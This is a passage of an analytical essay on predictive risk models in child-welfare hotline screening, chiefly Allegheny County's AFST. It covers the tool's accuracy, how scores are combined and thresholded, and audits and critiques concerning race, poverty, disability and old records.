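Whether 113 correct flags out of 238 is good enough depends partly on what an agency would use instead. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that in the California trial described earlier, 74.9% of the children in the model's top 7% entered placement, compared with 50.3% of those in the top 7% from the Structured Decision Making form.

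The two groups are the same size, so the model could not have gained its advantage by flagging fewer families, which makes this comparison fairer than most. However, it covers only one cutoff. It also doesn't show that California's model is better than Pittsburgh's, even though 74.9% is well above 47.6%. A flag that covers 7% of cases includes only the most extreme scores, so it will usually be right more often than one that covers 24%.

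*Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), an issue brief published in March by the US Administration for Children and Families (ACF), makes the broader claim that automated models are more accurate than manual tools, and that the manual tools' questions and weights have "minimal predictive accuracy". The California results support the first point but fit the second less well, because half the children in the form's top group entered placement. Unless placement was very common among all the children in the trial, the form gave staff useful information.

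### Tests in other places and later years

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a LASSO model that a large county in the western United States introduced at its hotline in December 2021. The developers trained it on about 221,500 rows from 2010 to 2014, with 460 features, mostly from child welfare records. When tested on much newer referrals, the model had an AUC of 0.762, almost the same as V2's, although it used no information about the current allegation.

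The researchers compared the scores with what happened to children referred between October 2020 and September 2023. Removals and re-referrals within about two years were both more common among children with higher scores. This is reassuring because the weights, which were based on referrals from up to a decade earlier, still ranked children in broadly the right order. The scores also predicted removal better than the staff's decisions did. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the staff, who were applying a legal standard about imminent harm and may have closed some referrals because the family already had a caseworker.

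In one part of this county's data, only about 2% of children were removed within two years. If a flag there performed as the AFST's does, catching 54% of the removals and 16% of the other cases, only about one flagged case in fifteen would end in removal, compared with almost half in Pittsburgh. An agency therefore can't tell from a model's AUC alone how often flagged cases will end in removal.

Allegheny County's Hello Baby programme shows the same thing from the other direction. It uses a LASSO model to offer voluntary support to families with newborns, and its scores play no part in hotline decisions. Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, tested the model on 13,155 births, with siblings and half-siblings kept together. The AUC was 0.93, far above the AFST's. Yet only 19.9% of the babies in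 the top 5% were removed by age three, though they accounted for 54.1% of all removals. (The paper attaches the names "recall" and "precision" to the wrong figures.)

The higher AUC probably reflects an easier task as much as a better model. Most families with a new baby have little or no history with the agencies whose records the model uses, so separating them from the few with a long history is fairly easy. Families reported to a hotline are more alike, because someone was worried enough to call about each of them.

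Vaithianathan and her co-authors also compared the Hello Baby scores with a combined measure of deaths from violence, accidents or maltreatment and near-deaths from maltreatment. Babies with scores in the top 5% were 5.5 times as likely as the others to have one of these outcomes (95% interval 3.4–9.0). There were about 93 cases among 52,520 births, which implies that roughly 21 were in the top 5% and most, roughly 72, were not.

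The February 2026 version of *Better Together?* also reports that the score in its Colorado trial county helped predict later physical harm found in statewide hospital records. A large set of records is not always enough to make a model accurate. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* found low-to-moderate accuracy for models that used only public health insurance claims, and advised against replacing human judgement with these models.

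Tests like these remain uncommon. In *Prediction models for maltreatment risk*, Ahmed and Shaban (2026) reviewed 14 studies of such models published since 2010. Most models ranked cases moderately well or very well. But few studies gave much evidence on calibration, few tested a model on data that wasn't used to build it, and many had weaknesses in their statistical analysis that could bias the results. The AFST has had more of this kind of testing than most models, although its own developers did much of it.

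## Converting predictions into scores and screening rules

The AFST's model estimates each child's chance of placement, but the hotline makes one decision for the whole referral. Allegheny County therefore needs rules for combining the children's estimates and for what staff should do with the result. The county can change these rules without refitting the model, and has done so more than once.

### From a new call to a single score

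The tool scores a new referral in five steps:

1. Staff enter the allegation and the members of the household into the case management system and look each person up in the data warehouse. Matching software searches for duplicate identity numbers but misses some.
2. The software calculates the features for each child.
3. It applies the stored weights and converts the total into a probability of placement.
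4. It turns each probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of the child records that the developers used to set the scale, so a child with a 20 has a predicted risk in the top 5%.
5. It takes the highest score of any child as the score for the referral.

The second step had problems at first, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The original software calculated about 1,000 variables, including many that no model used, and each had its own script. Screeners said the software was slow and sometimes timed out before producing a score. Some scripts also searched the tables where data would later be stored, but during a call the data were still in temporary tables.

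Staff must run the tool before they finalise a decision. In April 2017 about 10% of referrals got no score, because the county had too little information on anyone involved. Under V1, staff screened in 23% of unscored referrals, compared with 31% of those in the lowest score category, even though a missing score is not evidence of low risk.

In the two-child example from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, V1 showed the screener a 15, which was the older child's re-referral score. V2's rule would use only the placement scores, 12 and 7, and show a 12. (In practice the placement scores would change too, because V2 has different features and weights.)

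A score of 12 means that the child's predicted risk is higher than that of about 55% of the child records used to set the scale. It does not mean a 12 in 20 chance of placement, and risk does not rise evenly from one score to the next. *Better Together?* reports that in a similar Colorado tool, the predicted chance of removal is under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The predicted chance therefore rises more than twice as much between scores of 15 and 20 as between 1 and 15.

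A score's meaning also depends on which referrals its scale is based on. Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, uses score bands based on referrals from the whole Denver area and Larimer County. Its families are typically at lower risk, so more than 5% of its children get each of the lowest scores.

### Taking the highest child's score

About 15% of child records score 18 to 20, but V2's high-risk protocol, which starts at 18, covered 24% of referrals. This is probably mainly because a referral with several children has several chances of a high score.

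Suppose a hotline receives 100 referrals with one child each and 100 with three, and 60 of the 400 children (15%) score 18 or higher. A referral falls under the protocol if any child on it scores that high. If high scores are equally common in both groups, 15 of the one-child referrals qualify, and the other 45 high-scoring children are in three-child families. Siblings often score alike, so suppose 12 of these families have two high-scoring children and 21 have one. Then 33 of the three-child referrals qualify, for a total of 48 out of 200 (24%). In this example, a three-child family is more than twice as likely as a one-child family to fall under the protocol, although its children are no more likely to score high.

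Family size may not explain the whole gap. The 24% matches the V2 test results, which covered only investigated referrals. If the developers set the bands using all referrals, more than 15% of investigated children would probably have scored 18 or higher.

Using the highest child's score for the household is a reasonable choice if the aim is to avoid missing a child in danger. One investigator can check on the whole household, and an average could obscure one child's very high score if three siblings scored low. But using the maximum also means that an error in one child's score can raise the household's score. If another person's jail record is linked to a child by mistake and raises that child's score, the siblings' correct scores can't offset it. An American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) audit of the tool later tested other ways of combining the scores.

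The maximum also has an odd effect on the protocol's age limit. The county requires a high score and a child under 16 on the referral, but the high score can come from an older child. If a 17-year-old with years in foster care scores 19 and her five-year-old brother scores 6, the referral falls under the high-risk protocol.

### Defaults and overrides

V1 marked some referrals as "mandatory screen-ins", a misleading name because supervisors could still close them. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) calls them "auto screen-in" referrals and explains that investigation was only the default. The county chose the threshold to include as many children as possible who were at heightened risk of death or near-death from abuse.

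Only the placement score counted towards this rule, but the number on the screen could come from the re-referral model, so a referral could show a 20 without triggering the default. Dropping the re-referral model in V2 removed this source of confusion.

Allegheny County introduced a low-risk protocol in November 2018. According to an April 2024 account from its Department of Human Services, the county later widened the protocol considerably.

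| Protocol | V2 rule | April 2024 rule | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | Highest score 18–20, with a child under 16 | Unchanged | Screen in |
| Low-risk | Highest score 1–10, with all children 12 or older | Highest score 1–12, with all children 7 or older | Screen out |

(The V2 report's own table gives the high-risk age limit as 16 or younger, but the text on the screen and the county's FAQ both use under 16.)

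In V2's tests, the low-risk rule applied to 4.1% of investigated referrals. A child entered placement within two years in 7.6% of those, or about three of every 1,000 referrals investigated. Because the rule applied to so few referrals, it covered few of the placements and would have spared few families an investigation.

The wider rule covers many more children of primary school age. If the current version still divides its scale into 5% bands, scores of 11 and 12 are above the median, so "low-risk" now includes some children with a higher predicted risk than most referred children. The county's 2024 paper does not report how many referrals the new rule covers or how often those referrals lead to placement.

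In the county's two-child example, neither V1 nor V2 would have set a default for the referral. Under the 2024 rule, the same placement scores would make closing it the default if both children were at least seven.

Those are the latest rules for which the county has published thresholds. The current web page from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the AFST as in use but does not give the protocols.

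When neither protocol applies, the screener sees the score on a bar that runs from green at 1 to red at 20. (V1 used a picture of a thermometer, which 44% of surveyed screeners found at least somewhat helpful.) When a protocol applies, its name replaces the score. The name makes the recommendation clear but hides the difference between an 18 and a 20, and between a 1 and a 12.

The software then preselects the default decision, which the supervisor can override. To close a high-risk referral, the supervisor must give a written reason, whereas staff ordinarily need a reason to investigate a family. The county says it chose such "nudges" because it worried that the score would otherwise have too much power over decisions.

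The county withholds the score from both investigators and the courts. An investigator therefore learns what the caller reported but not whether a high score contributed to the decision to visit.

### Designs in Colorado and Los Angeles

Other counties show similar predictions to different people, at different times and in different forms.

| County | When staff see the result | What they see | Who sees it | Default decision |
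|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny (2024) | Before the screening decision | A number or a protocol name | Screener and supervisor | At both ends of the scale |
| Douglas (2019) | After a preliminary decision | A number | Screening team or supervisor | None |
| Larimer (2020–2022 trial) | During the team's discussion | Each child's number and chance of removal | Screening team | None |
| Los Angeles (2021 pilot) | After the decision to investigate | A label on about one investigation in ten | All staff on the investigation | None |

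#### Douglas County: the score comes last

In Douglas County, a team with at least one supervisor and two caseworkers discusses most referrals the next morning. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes how the county decided when these teams should see the score. Showing it at the start could save time and keep a team from settling too early on its first impression. But staff worried that a team would see a high score and screen the referral in without further thought.

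Over four weeks, the county tried showing the score before or after the team reached a preliminary decision. It chose to show the score afterward, and the team could then reconsider. This encourages staff to think about the referral for themselves first, though a team that has already agreed may be reluctant to change its mind.

Douglas County set no score at which staff had to investigate, but it planned to have managers review referrals that a team wanted to close despite a high score. This review would provide some of the scrutiny that Allegheny's written override provides, without setting a default decision.

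The county also debated whether investigators should see the score. If a high score had prompted the visit, an investigator who knew only about a minor allegation might not understand why the visit was needed and might miss a chance to offer help. But seeing the score could interfere with the investigator's own judgement. The county withheld the score and tried not to assign investigations to caseworkers who had sat on the screening team for the same referral.

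Record matching also limited the design. The state's system matched people overnight, so the score came too late for urgent calls. Records had to match exactly on first name, last name, Social Security number and date of birth, so a missing birth date could hide part of someone's history. Vaithianathan and colleagues found that the method worked well overall but suggested extra rules, which the county adopted.

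#### Larimer County: a score for each child

*Better Together?* does not name the county where its trial took place, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies it as Larimer. Teams there also meet in the morning. After someone reads out the caller's allegation, a team member, usually the supervisor, can open the tool. Teams don't have to use it, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

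The screen lists every child's score and displays the highest most prominently, so a team can see whether all the children score high or only one does, which Allegheny's single number does not show. The predicted chance of removal appears as a percentage in a corner. Workers seem to have discussed only the 1 to 20 scores, although the percentages show much more clearly how steeply risk rises among the highest scores.

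The model does not include the current allegation, so staff training stressed cases in which the score should not determine whether to investigate. State law requires an investigation of a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history with the agency. A child with a long history may have a high score, but staff should not investigate if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

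Larimer did not give investigators access to the tool. *Better Together?* says investigators could in theory have found the score in the team's notes or attended the discussion, but its researchers heard of no investigator who consulted the score.

#### Los Angeles: supervising investigations

Los Angeles County uses its model only after the hotline has screened a referral in. California's social services department had advised against using a predictive model at any specific decision point, but suggested that one might help direct services or manage staff assignments. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting design, which the county introduced in three offices in August 2021.

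The model runs each night on open investigations. If an investigation is in the top 10% for predicted risk of placement and involves at least one child aged ten or younger, the software labels it for "enhanced support". The rule includes an age limit because 90% of child maltreatment deaths involve children in that age group. Staff see no number, and the other investigations get no label. The developers chose the label to avoid a term that might stigmatise families or clash with the risk levels on the state's existing forms.

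The label appears in a report that supervisors already use, and it is meant to prompt earlier consultations, teamwork and links to services. One of the examples in Los Angeles County DCFS's *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (2022) is a five-year-old girl reported because her caretaker was unable to look after her. Her record contained two substantiated neglect allegations and an earlier case opened for services at home. (DCFS is the county's Department of Children and Family Services.)

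Supervisors in the pilot offices can also open a summary of the family's child protection history for any investigation, whether or not it has the label. The summary gives them some of the facts behind a prediction. The county also reviews closed investigations of Black children with low predicted risk and no substantiated allegation. Reviewers listen to the hotline recordings to judge whether staff could safely have avoided investigating.

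The developers trained the model on investigated children and Los Angeles County applies it only to investigated children, which avoids much of the selective labels problem. The label also cannot cause an investigation. But caseworkers who may recommend a removal can see the label, so Los Angeles lacks the protection against self-fulfilling predictions that Allegheny gets from hiding the score. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues argue that workers and supervisors both need the label to give families the intended support. That is a fair reason, but showing it to them makes the result depend heavily on whether they respond with help or with suspicion.

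Los Angeles County decided in September 2024 to keep the tool permanently and extend it to three more offices, according to the county DCFS's *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety*.

### Where to set the threshold

Any threshold an agency sets is a trade-off between missed cases and needless investigations. Better predictions can improve that trade-off, but the agency must still decide which error matters more.

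A simple calculation makes the judgement explicit. Suppose an agency considers it k times as bad to miss a case that would lead to placement as to investigate a family needlessly. If p is the chance of placement, it should investigate when

p × k > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + k)

If the two errors are equally bad, k is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If a missed case is six times as bad, the threshold falls to about 14%. On Larimer's scale, those thresholds correspond to scores of about 20 and 15. This calculation treats placement as a good measure of danger and assumes that an investigation would help, so it is more useful for showing the values behind a threshold than for finding the right one.

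Counties have also chosen cutoffs for practical reasons. Los Angeles decided to flag 10% of investigations because it considered that a manageable number for supervisors to give extra attention. In tests of the model, this cutoff would have flagged 99 of every 1,000 investigated children, of whom 56 entered placement within two years. Another 82 of the 1,000 entered placement without being flagged.

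The Los Angeles developers also looked at 19 child homicide victims whom the county had investigated before their deaths. The model would have flagged ten of them (53%) at some point, compared with 9.9% of children who did not die. The flag was clearly related to the danger, but it would have missed the other nine victims. A lower threshold might have included more of them, but supervisors would have had to divide their attention among many more families.

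Agencies also face a policy choice about how binding a threshold should be. *Better Together?* concludes that requiring an investigation above a certain score would be unlikely to help in Larimer, because workers with access to the tool could identify high-scoring children who later came to little harm. A strict rule would have prevented them from acting on what they knew. The argument may be weaker for the AFST, which already partly accounts for the current allegation.

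In 2019, by contrast, Allegheny County was considering a stronger approach for very high and very low scores. Its defaults had only slightly increased agreement with the model (supervisors had followed V1's default in 61% of cases).

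## Checking what the historical records carry into the score

In Allegheny County, a score of 18 or more usually makes an investigation the default. Families reach that score mostly because of what various agencies have recorded about their past. Critics object to these records on several grounds, and researchers have tested some of their claims much better than others.

### Families who pay privately

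The best-known critic is the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who studied the AFST for a book on automated systems and the poor. In Scientific American's *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse* (2018), she argues that a parent who gets drug treatment through a public programme leaves a record in the county's data warehouse, while a wealthier parent who pays a private doctor for it, or hires a nanny when things get difficult, does not. Eubanks concludes that the model treats the use of public services as a danger to children and may miss abuse in professional households.

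Speaking for the county, Erin Dalton told Eubanks, "We definitely oversample the poor," and added that all of the county's data systems were biased but could still help to protect children. The county disputes, however, that the tool targets poor families. Eubanks (2018) replied that the county's own statement implied that receiving public services raised the score for 55% of families. By that figure, it did not raise the score for the other 45%, so a record of using services does not always count against a family.

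V2 no longer uses public benefits records, but it still uses data on jail and public behavioural health services, and it adds data on Medicaid-funded births. Poor families still leave more records than rich ones. Eubanks does not test whether this makes the score overlook danger in better-off families. The county's hospital match could be used to test this, because most children in the county use that hospital whatever their family's income. However, the V2 report breaks down the injury results by race but not by income.

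### Communities that are reported more often

Eubanks also argues that most of the racial gap in child protection arises before a screener makes any decision. By her account, people in Allegheny County report Black families about three times as often as white families, and biracial families about four times as often. Screeners add little to the gap. In a 2010 study she cites, they screened in 69% of cases involving Black or biracial children and 65% of those involving white children.

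V2 no longer predicts future calls, but it still uses the number of past calls to calculate the score. If two children live in similar conditions but one has neighbours and teachers who are quicker to call the hotline, that child will have more past referrals and probably a higher score.

The usual reply is that people may report some communities more often because children there need more help. In an ethical review published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services in 2017, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill wrote that the gap may not be a cause for concern if it reflects a real difference in need, but may be an ethical problem if it reflects racial bias. A footnote adds that the developers' research seemed to show that poverty was not enough to explain the differences in referral and placement. This makes poverty alone a less likely explanation, but it does not establish that prejudice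 accounts for the rest.

### How an unfounded referral raises a later score

An investigation can add to a family's record even when it finds nothing wrong. In this made-up example, two eight-year-old girls live in identical circumstances, and neither family has any prior record. In March, a neighbour angry about noise falsely reports the first family. The investigator finds no maltreatment but suggests counselling for the exhausted mother, who goes to a public clinic. In October, a teacher reports both girls for coming to school hungry.

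Suppose the model is

z = −2.5 + 0.4 × (referrals in past year) + 0.3 × (parent has a behavioural health history)

| October referral | First girl | Second girl |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals in past year | 1 | 0 |
| Parent has a behavioural health history | 1 | 0 |
| z | −1.8 | −2.5 |
| Predicted chance of placement | 14.2% | 7.6% |

The false report alone raises the first girl's predicted chance from 7.6% to 10.9%, and the counselling accounts for the rest of the increase. If the two girls' chances correspond to scores of 15 and 11, the second girl falls under the 2024 low-risk protocol, and staff close her referral by default. The first girl's referral has no such default, so staff are more likely to investigate her family again. A second investigation could lead to an open case, and V2 also has features for earlier case openings.

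Part of the effect fades as the March referral drops out of the one-year count the following spring and out of V2's longest referral window six months later. The mother's treatment history remains, as do mandatory referrals, which the county now keeps even after the state has expunged them.

The model learned the weight of 0.4 from all past referrals, including baseless ones, so the weight would be smaller if many earlier calls had been malicious. The prediction can therefore be right on average for children with one recent referral and still be wrong for this girl, who differs from her classmate only in having a hostile neighbour and a mother who accepted help.

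This feedback follows from how the features work, but the size of its effect in real cases is unknown. Measuring it would require comparing the later scores of similar families, some of whom were investigated and some of whom were not. The auditors who examined the tool in 2023 raised the problem but said they were not trying to resolve it.

### Records that never expire

Some features record whether something has *ever* happened. The AFST has used such features for the county jail, juvenile probation and public benefits. The jail feature still flags a father at 45 if he spent one night in jail at 19, even if no conviction followed.

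*The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, counted how many referred households these features covered from 2010 to 2014.

| At least one person on the referral has ever had | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| A juvenile probation record | 27% | 9% |
| A county jail record | 65% | 40% |
| A public benefits record | 97% | 80% |

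Following the county's practice, the auditors counted a household as Black if the data recorded anyone on the referral as Black. A referral that names more people is more likely to meet that definition and more likely to include someone with a record. Referral size may therefore explain part of each gap, though the juvenile probation gap is probably too wide for it to explain fully.

The benefits row is also relevant to Eubanks's argument. Nearly every Black household reported to the hotline had a benefits record, so a feature that only records whether one exists can hardly distinguish between these households. It mostly separates out the minority of families, more of them non-Black, who have never used these programmes.

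*Not magic* (Ho and Burke, Associated Press, March 2023) describes what permanent records mean for one parent, Charity Chandler-Cole, a member of Los Angeles County's commission for children and families. As a teenager, she entered foster care after an arrest for shoplifting underwear for her younger sister, an offence that was later expunged. Years afterwards, social workers came to her apartment because someone had reported that a grand piano had been thrown at her nephew, although she did not own a piano. She fears that the local model could still count all of this against her. According to the article, the model's developers excluded criminal history, so her arrest may not count, but her time in foster care and the false report might.

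The same developers left criminal history and ZIP codes out of the Los Angeles model to address concerns about racial bias, but kept both in the Pittsburgh model. The auditors argue that decisions like these are policy choices, even when developers treat them as technical ones. They also cite a footnote in the V1 report that describes the cutoff for selecting features as "rather arbitrary" and the result of trial and error.

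### Retraining the model without the disputed data

The audit is the most detailed outside test of these objections. The county gave the auditors nearly the same child records the developers used for V2, split into the same training and test sets, with roughly 800 variables. It also gave them three months of live data from early 2021 and the weights for V1, V2 and the model in use in July 2021, which the auditors call V2.1. They had the weights for V3 but not its training data, so most of their results concern V2.1. They asked the county for comment twice before publishing and received none.

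The auditors repeated the developers' LASSO procedure after removing one group of features at a time, and then all the groups together. (They also describe the procedure more exactly than the V2 report does. The developers chose the largest penalty whose AUC was within one standard error of the best, which favours a model with fewer features.)

The AUC was 0.739 with every feature and 0.737 when either the juvenile probation data or the "ever" features were removed. Removing the behavioural health data, or all three groups at once, lowered the AUC by less than 0.01. By comparison, the 95% interval for V2's published AUC extends about 0.012 on either side. On this measure, the county gained almost nothing from the data that people object to most.

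In referrals with at least five individual records, the high-risk protocol covered 47.4% of Black households and 30% of others. Removing the "ever" features narrowed this gap only slightly, from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6. Removing the juvenile probation data reduced the high-risk share among families with such records by more than 10%, but the model still labeled most of these families high-risk.

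Accuracy barely changed and the gap persisted partly because LASSO can replace a removed feature with others that carry similar information. For example, a teenager who has been on probation has often been in placement too, and the model still counts placements. An agency can therefore remove a feature that offends people without greatly changing which families the model flags.

The accuracy result has a weakness that two of the auditors have described themselves. *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023), which they co-wrote, argues that comparisons of AUC ignore decision thresholds, statistical uncertainty and differences between protected groups. Two models with almost the same AUC can flag different families. To show that the disputed data are unnecessary, the auditors would also need to report how many placements each model identifies at a score of 18.

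These tests also did not remove the counts of past referrals, investigations and placements, so the audit does not show how much the family's history with the agency contributes to racial differences in the scores. That history makes up the largest share of V2's features.

### One score for a whole household

The auditors next examined what happens when the county turns several children's scores into one. In their example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18 respectively, and the youngest is the alleged victim. The screener could see all three scores, or only the alleged victim's 5. Under the county's rule, the family falls under the high-risk protocol because of the 15-year-old's score.

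When each child is scored individually, Black and non-Black families have similar score distributions except at 1 and 20. When each household is assigned the highest score among its children, scores rise for everyone, but more for Black households. The protocol would have labeled 33% of Black households high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. The number of children does not explain this difference, because Black households also scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children.

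The auditors compared six combinations of scoring rules and outcomes. The tool often did best when they scored and followed each child separately, which is how the developers had generally tested it. When they gave each household one score, as the hotline does, they sometimes found lower AUCs, more false positives and wider racial gaps.

This is strong evidence that the choice of rule matters, and that the tool in the published tests differs slightly from the one screeners use. The gap between 33% and 20% does not by itself show that the scores are wrong, because placement rates also differ by race. But an agency could easily replace the highest-score rule by showing every child's score, as Larimer County does, without retraining the model.

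### No way to contest a record

A family that wanted to correct its record would first need to know that a score existed. Anjana Samant, an ACLU lawyer who worked on the audit, says in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* (2023) that the ACLU knows of no agency that tells investigated parents or their lawyers the score. Allegheny County's screeners cannot help much, because they see the result but not the value of each feature, and can only guess whether a high score comes from, for example, an old jail record.

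The secrecy is meant to protect families. Dare and Gambrill recommended restricting the score to trained staff who need it, because a "high-risk" label can stigmatise a family and influence how professionals treat it. The county followed that advice. But keeping the score from investigators does not require keeping it from parents. The county could also let families check the underlying records for errors, such as another man's jail stay, without showing anyone the score.

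The auditors regard the "ever" features themselves as a denial of recourse. Even with a perfect process for correcting errors, such as a jail record that belongs to someone else, a parent could not change a true record from twenty years ago.

### The disability objection

Ho and Burke's investigation centres on Lauren and Andrew Hackney, a Pittsburgh couple with disabilities. Lauren has attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, which affects her memory, and Andrew has a comprehension disorder and nerve damage from a stroke. In 2021, during a national shortage of baby formula, their seven-month-old daughter began refusing her bottles. They changed brands, consulted her pediatrician and followed his advice to take her to the emergency room. As she was recovering, child welfare officials took her into foster care. The ABA Journal reported that she was still in foster care about two years later.

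The Hackneys wonder whether the AFST singled them out because of their disabilities, but the county will not disclose whether they had a high score. The case is poor evidence about the tool either way, because hospital staff had apparently reported a dehydrated and malnourished baby, and screeners might well have chosen to investigate without any score. The couple's lawyer, Robin Frank, says a caseworker told them that "the machine has labeled you as high-risk". Frank is relaying what her clients heard, but if the account is accurate, the score reached someone who was not supposed to see it.

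The audit has better evidence on disability. It found three behavioural health features with nonzero weight in V2.1, and children in the data whose features were identical except for whether the alleged perpetrator had a behavioural health history. The children linked to such a history scored up to three points higher, enough to move a referral from 15 to the high-risk threshold of 18. Only people who used public services have these records, so two parents with the same illness can have different scores because one had private insurance.

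The fields have changed between versions, and the county and its critics are sometimes describing different models.

| Version | Behavioural health information used |
|---|---|
| V1 (2016) | Events linked to particular diagnoses, such as neurotic disorders and substance use |
| V2 (2018) | Whether a person had ever received a service, and the days since the last one |
| V2.1 (in use in 2021) | Any history for the child listed as victim; any history for the alleged perpetrator; days since a parent's last service |
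| V3 (in use in 2023) | Recorded diagnoses of several behavioural and mental health disorders |

V1 also used Supplemental Security Income, a benefit that many disabled people receive. The county told reporters that it had sometimes removed data points related to disability, according to Associated Press' *Child welfare algorithm faces scrutiny* (2023). It did so in V2, but the audit shows that the model was using diagnoses again by 2023, as the developers had planned in 2019. The county labels scores from July 2019 onwards as V3, so the model that the auditors call V2.1 may be an early form of the county's V3.

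Robyn Powell, a law professor who specialises in the rights of disabled parents, argues that the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids public agencies from using screening criteria that single out disabled people. The US Justice Department was looking into the same issue in 2023. Emily Putnam-Hornstein replies that every child welfare risk assessment she knows of, on paper or on a computer, considers parents' mental health and substance use. This shows that the practice is common, but if Powell is right about the law, the paper forms may also violate the Act.

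The county defends using the data, saying that they help predict the outcome and that parents with disabilities may need additional support. Traci LaLiberte of the University of Minnesota counters that there is no evidence disabled parents harm their children more often than other parents do, although they are overrepresented in the system. Both could be right, because the model predicts placement, and agencies have a long history of removing children from disabled parents. A diagnosis could therefore predict removal without predicting harm. Checking each of the three features against the hospital injury records would help settle this, but the published hospital tests cover only the whole score.

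### The same records as before

The county's most direct defence is that screeners could already see all the information the tool uses, although De-Arteaga and colleagues note that screeners found it hard to use systematically. In this view, removing the jail records from the model would not remove them from the decision, because screeners would still consult them, but unevenly.

That is a good answer to the complaint that the tool invades families' privacy in a new way, but a weaker one to the complaint about old records. A busy screener might never have opened a juvenile probation file from 1998, or might have read it and decided it no longer mattered. The software always includes the file and gives it the same weight for every family.

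Dare and Gambrill relied on the same argument in their review, but with a condition. They thought that using the data without consent was acceptable partly because a diligent screener could in principle have found the same information. They also thought it mattered that the county would score a family only after someone had called, instead of scoring every child at birth. (The county's later Hello Baby model does score newborns, but only to offer voluntary support.)

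Dare and Gambrill's central argument compares the model with the judgement of staff, which is also subject to error and racial bias. Staff will make these decisions with or without a model, and a more accurate method leads to fewer needless investigations and fewer missed children. Dare and Gambrill therefore found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate method. Their conditions included staff training, continuing checks, effective services for families and enough money to provide them.

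The comparison with existing practice is fair, and critics often neglect it. The appeal to accuracy is weaker, because the reviewers judged the tool before its launch, on the developers' account of it, and because accuracy here means how well the tool predicts placement. If models with and without probation or disability data are about equally accurate, as the audit suggests, the duty to use the most accurate model doesn't settle which one the county should choose. The county can drop the disputed features and still keep most of what Dare and Gambrill wanted to protect.

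Defenders can also point to the hospital research, in which children with high scores had more injuries, but that does not show that every feature in the score contributes to the result or that the weight on a particular old record is fair. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) directly studies the separate question of whether the tool narrows or widens racial gaps once screeners use it.

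The reviewers noted a finding by the developers that complicates the county's approach. Staff were then required to make a field screen for children under seven, and in those cases they were more inclined to screen out Black children. For older children, with no such requirement, they were more inclined to screen Black children in. A visit seemed to correct some of the bias in who gets reported. When the county launched the AFST, it lowered the age for mandatory field screens, though it also let staff make optional ones at any age.

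### What parents and workers said about the data

The county held six community meetings about the project. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) recounts that presenters there said the tool used only data the county already collected and owned. This addressed whether the county would gather more information, but not whether it should use the information it had to score families. The same paper notes that the outside stakeholders named in the county's process evaluation were agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge.

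Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, held seven online workshops about predictive systems with 35 people. The participants included 14 parents affected by the child welfare system, as well as caseworkers, lawyers and parent advocates. Many were workers who had themselves been investigated. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current predictive models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Only one participant trusted child protection agencies to make unbiased decisions.

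Several participants said that the records describe the agency more than the parents. The head of a private child welfare agency, who had been in foster care herself, said that six open cases meant the agency had failed to help six times. She wanted any model to include who the caseworker was and what help the family had received. Ten participants objected to using ZIP codes or demographic data. One parent said it was unfair to judge her by how many of her neighbours had had a case.

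Participants also described feedback that counts of past referrals would not reveal. One parent had called a domestic violence hotline and ended up under investigation, with her child in foster care. Another said that communities hide their struggles because asking for help brings scrutiny. Eubanks similarly predicts that fear of a high score could keep parents away from services and add to the stress that leads to maltreatment. The workshops show that some parents have this fear, but neither source measures whether it changes how many people seek help.

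A few participants saw some benefit. One who licensed facilities for a human services department thought that a model with better data could reduce individual workers' bias while larger reforms were under way. Others proposed using the same methods to evaluate caseworkers and services, or to advise teachers and doctors when a family needs help instead of a report. Some wanted to use predictions to direct childcare, housing or money to families, but others feared that this too would bring more surveillance.

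The study does not show what families in Pittsburgh think. Most participants lived in New York or California, 13 of the recruits came through an organisation for affected parents, and very few had been foster children. People who had been left in dangerous homes as children might weigh the two kinds of error differently. The objections are still informed, since more than half of the participants had worked in child welfare or trained for it.

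## Checking how call screeners use the score

Hotline staff can misuse a risk score by following it when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. If the score is too low, they may close a referral on a child in danger, and if it is too high, they may investigate a family needlessly. They can also ignore a score that is right, which is called algorithm aversion and often begins after people have seen a tool make mistakes.

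Staff can override the score without misusing it. The AFST estimates the chance of placement over two years, and a supervisor may accept that estimate but close the referral because a caseworker visited the family last week. Researchers therefore can't tell from an override rate whether staff use the score well; they need to know which scores were wrong.

### When the screen showed wrong scores

The false zeros in the AFST's first software allowed such a check, which no agency could ethically set up by showing staff wrong scores on purpose. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the score each referral should have had and compared it with the one staff saw. They excluded referrals that had no score, that the law required staff to investigate, or that involved families already under investigation, which left 11,802 referrals up to December 2017.

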